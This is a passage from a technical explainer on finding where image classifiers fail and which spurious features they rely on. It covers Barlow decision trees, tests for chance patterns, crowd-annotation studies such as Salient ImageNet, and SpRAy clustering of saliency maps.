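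Because δ is an absolute difference, it also requires a larger relative increase in error rate for more accurate classes. For a class with a base error rate of 5%, a leaf needs three times that rate to pass, while for a class with a base rate of 66% it needs only 1.15 times. If the base rate is above 90%, no leaf can pass.

### Reading a longer path

A tree with one split gives a rule that uses a single feature. Deeper trees give rules that combine features, and it helps to follow the numbers down the path. The example below adds two invented splits to the purse tree.

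| Conditions so far | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 401 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Feature 1456 low | 615 | 257 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| and feature A high | 250 | 140 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| and feature B low | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Each condition raises the error rate and lowers the coverage. The final leaf has an error rate of 70%, but it only just passes τ, and an annotator has to interpret three features to describe it. Every row is also a cluster, so an engineer may prefer to stop at an earlier one. If the last condition had raised the error rate only from 0.56 to 0.57, there would be little reason to keep it.

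The tree split on feature A because it separated errors among purses with a low value for feature 1456. Feature A may have no such effect on other purses, so the path does not show that a high value for feature A is a general cause of failure.

Some paths are also hard to describe. A path may test the same feature twice and select images whose value falls within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.36. If the feature is a buckle, it is hard to judge by eye whether an image shows some of it but not much. A low value means the feature is mostly missing, so the images may have nothing visible in common. Rules are much easier to read when the inputs already have names, as the settings of an image simulator do.

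Algorithm 1 doesn't check whether the images in a leaf look alike. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding slices that have a raised error rate and are as coherent as possible, so that they are easier to interpret. In Barlow, annotators judge coherence, and they may find that a leaf that scores very well is hard to describe.

### What more depth adds

Singla and colleagues grew trees of depth 1 and depth 3 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked whether the most important leaf of each tree passed both thresholds. The table shows the share of classes for which it did.

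| Inspected network | Grouping | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Label | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Prediction | 21.1% | 64.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Label | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Prediction | 78.7% | 80.4% |

For the standard network, two more levels greatly increase the share, tripling it in the prediction groupings. A single feature often separates the errors too weakly to reach δ, and a combination of features can do better. For the robust network, the extra levels change little in the prediction groupings and reduce the share in the label groupings. The likely reason is that a single split was already enough for nearly every class, and further splits lower each leaf's coverage by dividing the errors among as many as eight leaves. If eight leaves shared the errors evenly, each would have 12.5% of them, well below τ.

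The share falls even though splitting a leaf in two never lowers ALER on the images used to grow the tree. A higher ALER at depth 3 is therefore not evidence by itself that the deeper tree is better.

The table can also undercount, because it includes only the most important leaf in each class. In the monastery class, the leaf with little greenery has about 280 images, an error rate of 63% and an importance of 0.225. The other leaf has an error rate of 32%, but its importance is 0.205 because it is much larger. If the leaf with little greenery had been a third smaller, with the same error rate and the same total number of errors in the class, the other leaf would have been the most important. The class would then have counted as a failure of the search, even though the leaf with little greenery would still have passed both thresholds.

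Singla and colleagues see the robust network's higher scores as a further reason to use robust networks, since their errors are easier to explain. They also acknowledge that the result is intuitive because the features come from the robust model, which seems the better interpretation. A ResNet-50 computes its class scores directly from its last-layer features, so a tree that uses the robust network's own features has an advantage in explaining that network's errors. An engineer would also gain little from easier explanations if they required a much less accurate network.

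### How much could be luck

Because a tree looks for the splits that best separate errors, it always finds some pattern, even if the features have nothing to do with the errors. It is therefore worth calculating how high ALER would be in that case.

Let leaf l have n_l of the N images. Its error coverage is n_l × ER(l) ÷ (N × BER), and substituting this into the definition of ALER gives

ALER = (1 ÷ BER) × Σ_l (n_l ÷ N) × ER(l)²

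The average of the leaves' error rates, weighted by size, is BER. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

ALER − BER = (1 ÷ BER) × Σ_l (n_l ÷ N) × (ER(l) − BER)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so ALER cannot be lower than BER, and the two are equal only if every leaf has the same error rate. Even a meaningless split will almost always raise ALER and so appear useful.

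The average size of this effect follows from the same formula. Suppose someone divides the images at random into L leaves of fixed sizes. The expected squared deviation of a leaf's error rate is then

BER × (1 − BER) ÷ n_l × (N − n_l) ÷ (N − 1)

Putting this into the formula and adding up the leaves gives a simple result:

average of (ALER − BER) = (1 − BER) × (L − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

If the features are unrelated to the errors, the expected gap between the ALER and the base error rate is less than 0.004 for a tree with 1,300 images, eight leaves and a base error rate of 0.3, which is negligible. With 50 images, the number in each class of ImageNet's validation set, the gap is 0.1. A developer could then report an ALER of 0.4 against a base rate of 0.3 even though the features did not explain the errors.

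The true inflation is larger, because Barlow searches 2,048 features for those that happen to fit, rather than splitting at random. If a class of 50 images with 15 errors is split at the median of a feature unrelated to the errors, the lower half will contain 12 or more of the errors about 0.6% of the time. Among 2,048 such features, about 12 would do this by chance. Each would produce a leaf with an error rate of at least 48% and a coverage of at least 80%, far above both thresholds. A single split on any of them would give an ALER of at least 0.408, whereas the formula for a random split gives an average of 0.314.

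The purse split gains 0.037 bits, which is too much to be explained by chance, even given how many splits the tree could choose from. A single random split of 1,300 images gains about 0.0006 bits on average. A tree could cut each of 2,048 features in up to 1,299 places, which makes about 2.7 million possible first splits. If these were all independent and unrelated to the errors, the best of them would typically gain about 0.015 bits by the usual large-sample approximation. The maillot split, which does not meet δ, gains about 0.022 bits, so it is probably not due to chance either.

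So δ and τ measure how large a failure mode is, but they are a poor guide to whether it is real, because a weak pattern in 1,300 images can be better supported than a strong one in 50.

Deeper trees need more caution even with 1,300 images. At a base error rate of 0.3, the smallest leaf that can reach both thresholds has about 195 images and 78 errors. A random group of that size would have that many errors roughly once in 2,000 tries, and the tree can choose among 2,048 features. Algorithm 1 scores each leaf on the same images used to grow the tree, so luck may account for some of the standard network's improvement at depth 3. It is hard to say how much without repeating the analysis.

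One way to find out is a shuffled-label test, which works as follows:

1. Keep the images and their features, but shuffle the error marks among the images at random. The number of errors stays the same, and any real connection with the features disappears.
2. Run the whole of Algorithm 1 again and record the highest importance, the ALER or whichever score the engineer cares about.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data.

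The second step has to include choosing the 20 features again. If the engineer keeps the original 20 and only regrows the tree, the test leaves out most of the search and makes the real result look more impressive than it is. Among 1,000 tested classes, about 50 should also fall in the top 5% of shuffles by chance.

A simpler check is to grow the tree on some of the images, fix the rule, and compute its error rate and coverage on the held-out images. The usage example in Domino's documentation similarly fits the tree to validation images and then assigns test images to its leaves. If a rule only fitted noise, its error rate on the held-out images should fall to about the base rate.

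ImageNet's validation set is too small to do this well for a single class. If the purse rule were exactly right, 50 new purse images would include about 24 in the lower group, with 10 errors, and 26 in the upper group, with 5 or 6 errors. A standard test at the 5% level would detect that difference at best about half the time. The tiger cat rule is easier to confirm, because we would expect about 11 errors among 13 images in the leaf and 14 among the other 37.

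An engineer could instead split the 1,300 training images in half, which leaves enough images for the purse rule. This would show whether the tree had fitted noise, but not whether the classifier behaves the same way on new photographs, since it was trained on both halves. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* requires a separate validation set because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. This is less of a worry for ResNet-50, which still misses 31% of its training purses. A network with 99.9% accuracy on its training images would make only one or two errors in a class of 1,300, too few for a tree to separate.

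### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which has the same first author as the Barlow paper, points out that Barlow can miss a spurious feature, such as the background, when a classifier gets its images right because of it. The classifier then makes few errors, the feature has little mutual information with them, and Barlow finds no failure mode. More data of the same kind would not remove this limitation.

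One example is the drake, a male duck, which a standard ResNet-50 classifies with 95.4% accuracy. Adding moderate noise to the regions of any one spurious feature, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Adding it to the regions of a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. The network apparently recognises drakes largely by their surroundings, which cannot be seen from its accuracy alone.

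Singla and Feizi's objection depends on how varied the photographs are. Suppose ResNet-50 misses 60 of 1,300 drakes, and 20 of the photographs show no water. If it misses 15 of those 20, the leaf without water has an error rate of 75% and contains a quarter of the errors. The split gains about 0.041 bits, slightly more than the purse split, so Barlow would probably find it. If only five photographs lack water and the network misses four of them, the leaf contains less than 7% of the errors and falls below τ. If every photograph shows water, no tree can find the problem, because the data contain no errors that would reveal it. The objection is therefore most serious for classes that photographers nearly always capture in the same setting.

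To avoid depending on errors, Singla and Feizi rank features by how much they contribute to the class score. For feature j and class i, the ranking value is

IV_ij = r̄_j(i) × w_ij

Here r̄_j(i) is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the robust network assigns to class i, and w_ij is the feature's weight in that network's score for the class. A feature ranks high if its mean activation and weight are both large. The values for all 2,048 features sum to the average class score, apart from a constant. Singla and Feizi call this quantity feature importance, but it is unrelated to the importance of a leaf in Barlow.

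Singla and Feizi kept the top five features for each of 232 classes, 1,160 in all. Crowd workers judged 160 of these features, spread across 93 classes, to be spurious. Each of the five ranks included at least 19 spurious features, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough search may need to look at more than five features per class.

A high rank doesn't establish that the standard network uses a feature, because the ranking is computed from the robust network's activations and weights. The evidence about drakes comes from adding noise to the images rather than from the ranking. The ranking also favours features that count towards a class. Water makes ResNet-50 more likely to miss a maillot, so it may well have a small or negative weight for that class and never reach the top five, but a tree grown on errors can find it. The ranking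 also doesn't show how many images the classifier gets wrong, or which ones. An engineer can have both lists annotated, since five features from the ranking and at most seven from a tree of depth 3 make no more than twelve per class.

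## Having annotators describe features and judge whether they are spurious

A decision tree of depth 3 gives an engineer up to seven numbered features per class. Annotators put into words what each feature responds to and judge whether that thing is part of the object the class names. The pictures may be enough for the description, but the judgement also depends on what people mean by "purse" or "dog".

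### Barlow's crowd study

Singla and colleagues tested the descriptions on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They ranked the ImageNet classes by the robust ResNet-50's error rate and took 20 each from the top, middle and bottom, once for label groupings and once for prediction groupings. For each of these 120 groupings, they visualized the ten features with the highest mutual information with failure, producing 1,200 visualizations.

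Each page had three sections: the photographs with the highest values for the feature, their saliency maps and the feature attacks. Workers described the feature in at most 3 words and again in at most 15. They then rated how easy the feature was to understand and how confident they felt, and chose the most useful section.

In all, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers. Each visualization received five, except for 29 that received four. Workers earned $0.50 an answer, or about $12 an hour, so an answer took roughly two and a half minutes. Describing the ten features of one grouping therefore cost about $25, compared with $585 for correcting one class's word lists at Pandora's rates.

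| Most useful section | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | 43.18% |
| Feature attack | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
| None | 7% |

These shares add up to 100%, so workers apparently could not choose the plain photographs, and anyone who found those sufficient had to answer "none". The shares also measure only what workers preferred. To learn whether saliency maps lead to better descriptions, the researchers would have had to hide the maps from some workers.

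The average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 for more than 800 of the 1,200 visualizations. Singla and colleagues consider this a lower bound on how useful the visualizations would be to engineers, who have more practice with such pictures. They may be right, but a worker can rate a feature as easy and still misread it.

The descriptions give some reason for doubt, because agreement among workers who described the same feature ranged from low to high, as measured by the similarity scores in the table.

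| Class | Workers' rating | Short descriptions | Similarity, short | Similarity, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Scuba diver | Easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Pole | Difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 | 0.47 |

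To calculate the scores, the researchers used Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They averaged the lists for the words in each description and took the cosine similarity between every two workers' averages:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The score for a feature is the average over all pairs of workers.

The paper's appendix gives five examples of features that workers found easy and five that they found difficult. The average similarity between short descriptions is 0.24 for the easy features and 0.21 for the difficult ones. For long descriptions, it is 0.42 for both. In these examples, workers agreed with one another hardly more on the easy features than on the difficult ones.

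However, the score of exactly zero for the scuba diver is odd. Two of the descriptions contain "faces" and "face", which should have similar lists, so the zero may come from a fault in the calculation, perhaps because a word was missing from the vocabulary. Without that feature, the short descriptions of the easy features average 0.30, a more noticeable advantage, but ten hand-picked examples can't settle the matter.

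The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Word2Vec often gives opposites such as "black" and "white" similar lists of numbers, because people use them in similar sentences. Longer descriptions may score higher partly because averaging many words blurs their differences. The paper doesn't give the similarity between descriptions of unrelated features, which would be a useful baseline. Reading the five scuba diver descriptions is more informative than their score, because it shows that an engineer couldn't use them to decide which photographs to collect.

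### Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft

Singla and colleagues also had 14 people at Microsoft who had applied machine learning to images try the whole method. Most were engineers or researchers, and the rest were data scientists and applied scientists. In a one-hour session, each imagined being on a team that was about to deploy the robust ResNet-50 and wanted to know where it failed.

Each participant first examined a grouping from a set of five whose most important features the crowd had rated easy to describe, then one chosen at random from the 120 groupings in the crowd study. For each grouping, participants saw a decision tree of depth 2, with the error rate, error coverage and images at every node, and a visualization of the feature used for each split.

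All 14 participants could describe the features of at least one grouping, and 10 could describe both. The other four had trouble with features that seemed to combine several things, such as sky and wires, with seeing how some features' appearance related to their value, or with both. These four wanted more than five examples.

The random grouping is the better test, because the first one was easy by design. At least 10 of the 14 people (71%) succeeded on the random grouping, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%. The robust network was also a favourable case, because Barlow's features come from that network.

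The participants named several features they considered spurious. One thought a feature for seat belts was really detecting hair. Another suspected the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. A third thought a feature for a dog's face was legitimate but insufficient, and wanted the network to use the legs and coat as well.

The most popular remedy was to collect more data. One participant proposed checking whether most of the tiger cats in the training set had green backgrounds and, if so, adding more varied photographs. The same person noticed that the network used one feature for both zebra patterns and spatulas, and suggested giving it enough capacity to learn a separate feature for each.

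Nobody checked whether these conclusions were right. The researchers didn't count how many seat belt photographs showed hair or retrain the network on more varied photographs of tiger cats. Participants were enthusiastic about the method in a private survey at the end, so the study is decent evidence that engineers can form hypotheses with Barlow and like doing so.

### Asking whether a feature belongs to the object

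The practitioners had to say whether a feature was necessary for the task or a spurious correlation. An overemphasized feature such as the purse's buckle fits neither answer. Singla and Feizi had a similar difficulty with crowd workers when they built Salient ImageNet. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, they asked workers whether the attribute was part of the object, which makes limbs a core feature.

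For each feature, a worker saw two panels. One showed the five photographs with the highest values among those that the robust network assigned to the class, together with their saliency maps and feature attacks. The other described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. The worker then chose what the red region of the saliency maps focused on:

- part of the main object, such as a cat's whiskers
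- a separate object, such as the branch a bird sits on
- the background, such as the water behind an albatross

A feature counted as spurious if at least three of five workers chose a separate object or the background. Workers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a reason for their answer, and the researchers rejected short or generic reasons. Workers earned $0.10 per answer, or about $8 an hour, which implies about 45 seconds per answer. That is less than a third of the time needed for a description in Barlow's study.

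Workers judged 160 features spurious, including all five for each of the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. Later evidence supports their judgement of the space bar features. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing a class from a classifier's output probabilities, found that typing scenes activate the space bar class whether or not the key is visible.

The workers' reasons revealed less than Singla and Feizi had hoped. The two counted more than 1,200 uses of the word "highlighted" and only 29 of "amplified", their term for the feature attacks, and concluded that workers relied mostly on the saliency maps. But workers had been told to ignore the attacks unless the red region covered several objects, and the question contained the word "highlighted". Many of the published reasons only restate the answer, for example that the focus is on the bird.

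None of the three choices covers overemphasized features. A worker who saw the purse's buckle highlighted would presumably call it part of the main object, so the feature would count as core, even though ResNet-50 fails more often when the buckle is missing. An engineer using this questionnaire to screen Barlow's features would have to keep the core ones and ask separately whether the object often appears without the attribute.

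Judging a feature spurious doesn't settle what to do about it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a matchstick whose bright flame hides the stick. The flame is spurious by the paper's definition, yet it is good evidence that the picture contains a match. The judgement also applies to only one class at a time. A feature that probably responds to mountains is spurious for skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes.

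### From five photographs to 260

Five photographs are little evidence about a whole class, so for each spurious feature Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs in the class with the highest values, about 5% of the class. They showed workers the top five and bottom five of these 65 and asked whether the saliency maps focused on the same attribute. A majority answered "same" for 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%.

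Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended both studies to all 1,000 classes and made the second one harder. From each class, they took the 260 photographs with the highest values, a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them in three panels. Workers marked any saliency map that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then compared the panels.

| | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
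| Pairs of class and feature | 4,370 | 630 |
| Pairs with a consistent focus | 4,216 | 547 |
| Share with a consistent focus | 96.48% | 86.83% |

Annotators found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes, and in 15 of them all five features were spurious. The focus was inconsistent for 13% of the spurious features but for less than 4% of the core ones, probably because a spurious attribute need not appear in every photograph. If water appears in only about 130 of a class's 1,300 photographs, at least half of the top 260 must contain no water.

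In these checks, workers judge only whether a feature focuses on the same thing across images. If every saliency map highlights the same patch of ground, they confirm that the feature is consistent, but they do not reconsider whether the ground is spurious.

For Barlow, the checks also cover the wrong end of the feature's range. In the purse class, 685 photographs lie at or above the rule's threshold, and even the larger study would stop at the 260th. A feature could respond to buckles in those 260 and to shiny clasps or zips in lower-ranked photographs, in which case "no buckle" would describe the leaf poorly.

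### Leaving out the saliency map

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, gave annotators no highlighted regions. They first replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a sparse one that computes each class score from about 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048. This lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 74% to 72%. They then looked for features that counted strongly towards two classes.

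For each such feature, annotators saw the class names and six photographs, the three from each class with the highest values for that feature. One page paired xylophones with ice lollies. Annotators said whether all six photographs shared a prominent pattern, described it in their own words, and marked for each class whether it was part of the object or its surroundings.

The second class helps narrow down what the feature responds to, partly replacing a saliency map. Six photographs of ice lollies have sticks, bright colours and hands in common, and the feature could be responding to any of these. Adding photographs of xylophones rules out most of them, perhaps leaving only the coloured bars. Singla and Feizi rightly object that photographs from different classes can still share several attributes. But an annotator who isn't shown a region highlighted in red has to find a pattern that occurs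 in all the photographs, and can answer that there isn't one.

Singla and Feizi also say that this approach can't analyse the failures of standard networks. This criticism applies to Wong and colleagues' study of misclassified images, which used a robust network, but their study of shared patterns used a standard ResNet-50. In that study, annotators could name the shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse last layer than with the original one.

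The study of misclassified images included a control that the Barlow and Salient ImageNet studies lack. The researchers selected errors that disappeared when they set a single feature to zero. Annotators saw the image and two synthetic pictures, each generated to raise one feature's value. They weren't shown the true or predicted class. One picture showed the main feature for the true class, and the other showed either the feature behind the error or a random one. Annotators said the feature behind the error matched the image in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for random features. The gap shows that they weren't just accepting any feature they were shown.

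### Combining units before people look

Salient ImageNet can miss a spurious feature without any mistake by the workers, because they only ever see five features per class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, changed what people look at. For a class k, they multiply each last-layer feature by its weight in the class score, which gives a list of contributions ψ(x) for every training image x. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most. Component l, with direction v_l, contributes this amount to the class score:

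α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × v_l · (ψ(x) − average ψ)

Adding up the contributions of all the components gives the class score, apart from a constant.

To see how this differs from Salient ImageNet's ranking, suppose one unit adds 2 to the score of every hummingbird photograph, and another adds 4 to the 15% that show a bird feeder and nothing to the rest. Their average contributions are 2 and 0.6, so a ranking by averages puts the first unit higher. Their variances are 0 and 2.04, so principal component analysis picks out the second. Neuhaus and colleagues did find a component for bird feeders, which they saw in 15% of the hummingbird photographs. None of Salient ImageNet's top five units captured this feature.

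To limit the work, they took the 128 components with the highest variance in each class and generated a synthetic picture for each, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A labeller marked a component as spurious only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
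2. The five training photographs with the highest values all contained that thing.
3. The Grad-CAM maps for the component lay mainly off the class object.

One machine learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, which is about 45 seconds per class and less than five seconds per component. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed the disputed ones, which left 322 in 233 classes. This check could catch false alarms but not spurious components that the first labeller had missed, because nobody re-examined the more than 9,600 other components.

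The conditions are strict because Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only harmful features, those that can trigger the class when the object is absent. They chose 100 of their classes for a test set, and Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of them. This comparison can't show what their own method missed, since the test set includes only classes where it had succeeded. It does show that annotators, however carefully they work, can miss a problem because of which features were chosen for them to judge.

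### Choosing a design

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three workers per unit summarised in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. The instructions said that the regions might show several different things. According to *DeViL* (2023), which reuses the data, each unit had 15 photographs, with everything outside the regions masked.

| Study | Photographs per item | Region marked | Annotators per item | Pay per answer |
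|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, crowd study | 6 | Yes | 5 | $0.50 |
| Singla and Feizi | 5 | Yes | 5 | $0.10 |
| Wong and colleagues, shared patterns | 6, from two classes | No | 5 | $0.07 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 5 | Yes | 1, plus a check | Not given |
| *Natural Language Descriptions* | 15 | Yes | 3 | $0.08 |

The practitioners' request for more than five photographs is reasonable, and looking at 15 takes little longer. Which photographs to show probably matters more. All of these designs ask people to describe the photographs with the highest values. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that such photographs can't show whether a description also fits lower values, or whether every image with the attribute activates the unit. For a Barlow rule, an engineer could add a few photographs with values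 just above and just below the threshold.

Checking the finished description against a wider sample is better still. At this stage, annotators only have to say whether each photograph contains a buckle. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate that labelling their whole dataset for one description would cost about $600. They reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels by sampling images more often when the unit was strongly active and an image-text model predicted that the attribute was present. An object detector can also do some of the labelling. In *SpurLens* (2025), people agreed with a detector about 89% of the time on whether a named attribute was present in ImageNet photographs.

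Some datasets already have labels for attributes such as wing colour. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features to such labels, which avoids a new study with people. This method works only for attributes that someone thought to label.

Five annotators is a sensible number for a clear question. Oikarinen and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about clear concepts such as "lizard" about 13% of the time. If workers err independently at that rate, a majority vote of three is wrong 4.6% of the time and a majority vote of five 1.8%. For an ambiguous question, the errors aren't independent, and more annotators may only repeat the same misreading.

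When annotators disagree, a majority vote treats three votes out of five the same as five out of five. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which accounts for both the size of the majority and how common each answer is. With an annotator error rate of 13%, each vote beyond a tie multiplies the odds by 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7. Salient ImageNet had 160 spurious features to 1,000 core ones, so the starting odds that a feature is spurious are 0.16. A three-to-two vote for "spurious" raises them to 1.07, a probability of about 52%. A four-to-one vote gives about 98%. The error rate may well be higher for this harder question, so a feature with a three-to-two vote should be checked again before anyone acts on it.

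Raw agreement can flatter a study for a similar reason. Two people who called 86% of features core at random would agree 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators can agree on 80% of features and still have a kappa of only 0.17, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports both measures for two annotators who assessed interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features. They agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible for 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.83. When they had to choose a category label, agreement fell to 70% and kappa to 0.58. Similarly, annotators may find it easier to agree that "greenery" describes a feature than to agree on whether greenery is spurious.

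Some disagreements between annotators shouldn't be settled by majority vote. If two annotators write "sky" and three write "wires", the feature may respond to both, and taking the majority answer would discard half of the description. An engineer should read the individual answers, and let annotators name several things or say they see no pattern.

Crowd workers can judge many features of everyday objects, but medical images may need a domain expert. Crowd workers know that a branch isn't part of a bird, and a definition with a few example photographs helps with less familiar objects. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from details such as a metal token on the X-ray, and a COVID-19 detector that relied on text markers. A layperson could probably tell that a token or text isn't part of a lung. But if the saliency map highlights a faint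 shadow beside the heart, only someone who reads X-rays can say whether it is a sign of the disease, normal anatomy or an effect of the patient's position.

Expertise doesn't help annotators recognize a spurious signal that has no specific location in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which saliency maps and feature attacks can't display. To detect these, an engineer needs records of the gender or race of the people pictured, and can then compare error rates between groups directly.

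## Clustering the saliency maps of misclassified images

In Barlow, people look at saliency maps only after a decision tree has picked out the features. Other methods start with the maps. A program computes a map for each image and clusters similar maps. Someone then looks at a few images from each cluster to work out what they have in common. The idea is that when a classifier makes several mistakes for the same reason, the maps for those images should be similar.

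These saliency maps come from the classifier being inspected, so the methods don't need a robust model or readable features. The methods described here use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network. LRP requires access to the classifier's internals, which Barlow does not.

### SpRAy and the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy looks for classifiers that give right answers for similarly bad reasons, so it clusters all the images of a class, including those the classifier gets right. It has these steps:

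1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, which produces a similarity graph.
4. Divide the graph into groups by spectral clustering.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group.

For the fourth step, let W be a matrix in which W_ij is 1 if a link joins maps i and j, and 0 otherwise. Let D be a matrix with the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The method then computes the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian,

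L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose maps 1, 2 and 3 all link to one another, and maps 4 and 5 link to each other. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each of the two groups.

Real groups are rarely so separate. If a stray link joins maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues, called the eigengap, still comes after the second, which indicates two groups. The eigenvectors of the smallest eigenvalues give each map a set of coordinates, which a standard clustering algorithm uses to assign the maps to groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which let them compare classes of different sizes.

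They applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. In the remaining two, it lay on a copyright tag near the bottom of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in one photograph after the researchers edited out the tag, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse after they pasted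 the tag onto it.

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading maps by hand, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known problem. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the neural network's maps, gave a single main group. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and aren't simply four kinds of horse picture.

The tag produced two groups because it was in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs. Two pixel maps are similar if the relevance falls in the same places, whatever the image shows there. Comparing maps this way works well for a tag that is always near the same corner, but a purse's buckle can be almost anywhere in the picture, so the maps of two purses with buckles might barely overlap.

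SpRAy also revealed a problem with the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network requires square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. This usually added plain blue strips above and below photographs of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use these strips to recognise aeroplanes. Padding these photographs with random noise instead sharply lowered the aeroplane score, while padding photographs of other things with sky blue tended to raise it.

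Neither the tag nor the padding is a failure mode by itself. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses more reliably when the tag was present, so it is more likely to misclassify horses without a tag or tagged pictures of something else. SpRAy can therefore reveal problems that Barlow misses because there are too few errors to analyse, such as a network's reliance on water to recognise drakes. But the engineer still has to work out which images the problem will affect and count the errors among them.

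### Ranking suspicious classes

With 20 classes, someone can compare the eigenvalues by eye. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, wanted to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they replaced this step with a score. They cluster the maps of each class in several ways and measure how well separated the clusters are each time, using Fisher discriminant analysis. The class's score τ is the average:

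τ = (1 ÷ number of clusterings) × Σ separability of each clustering

Separability is high if the clusters are far apart and the maps within each are close together. For points on a line, one can see this by dividing the sum of the squared distances from each cluster's mean to the overall mean by the sum of the squared distances from each point to its own cluster's mean. This ratio is 50 ÷ 1 = 50 for the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11}, but only 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for {0, 1} and {2, 3}.

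To check the ranking on VGG-16, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a suspicious artefact. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had one. In the other two sets, it did little better than chance, and even a very low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artefacts.

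The search found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, and stoles worn by mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. The "laptop" class stood out because it contains many near-copies of one computer-generated picture. Near-copies form a very distinct cluster, but they harm the classifier only if it learns something from them that doesn't hold for other laptops, so someone still has to look at the clusters.

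A network can learn a shortcut and still have a low score, as a test with handwritten digits showed. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the images of one digit and trained a network on them all, repeating this for each of the ten digits. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six digits. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, so it had learned the shortcut, yet its score was close to zero.

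### The 2026 reproducibility study

In these studies, the method's developers also judged whether it had worked. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets whose misleading feature they already knew. Both are at the Technical University of Berlin, where some of SpRAy's developers also worked, so the study isn't wholly independent.

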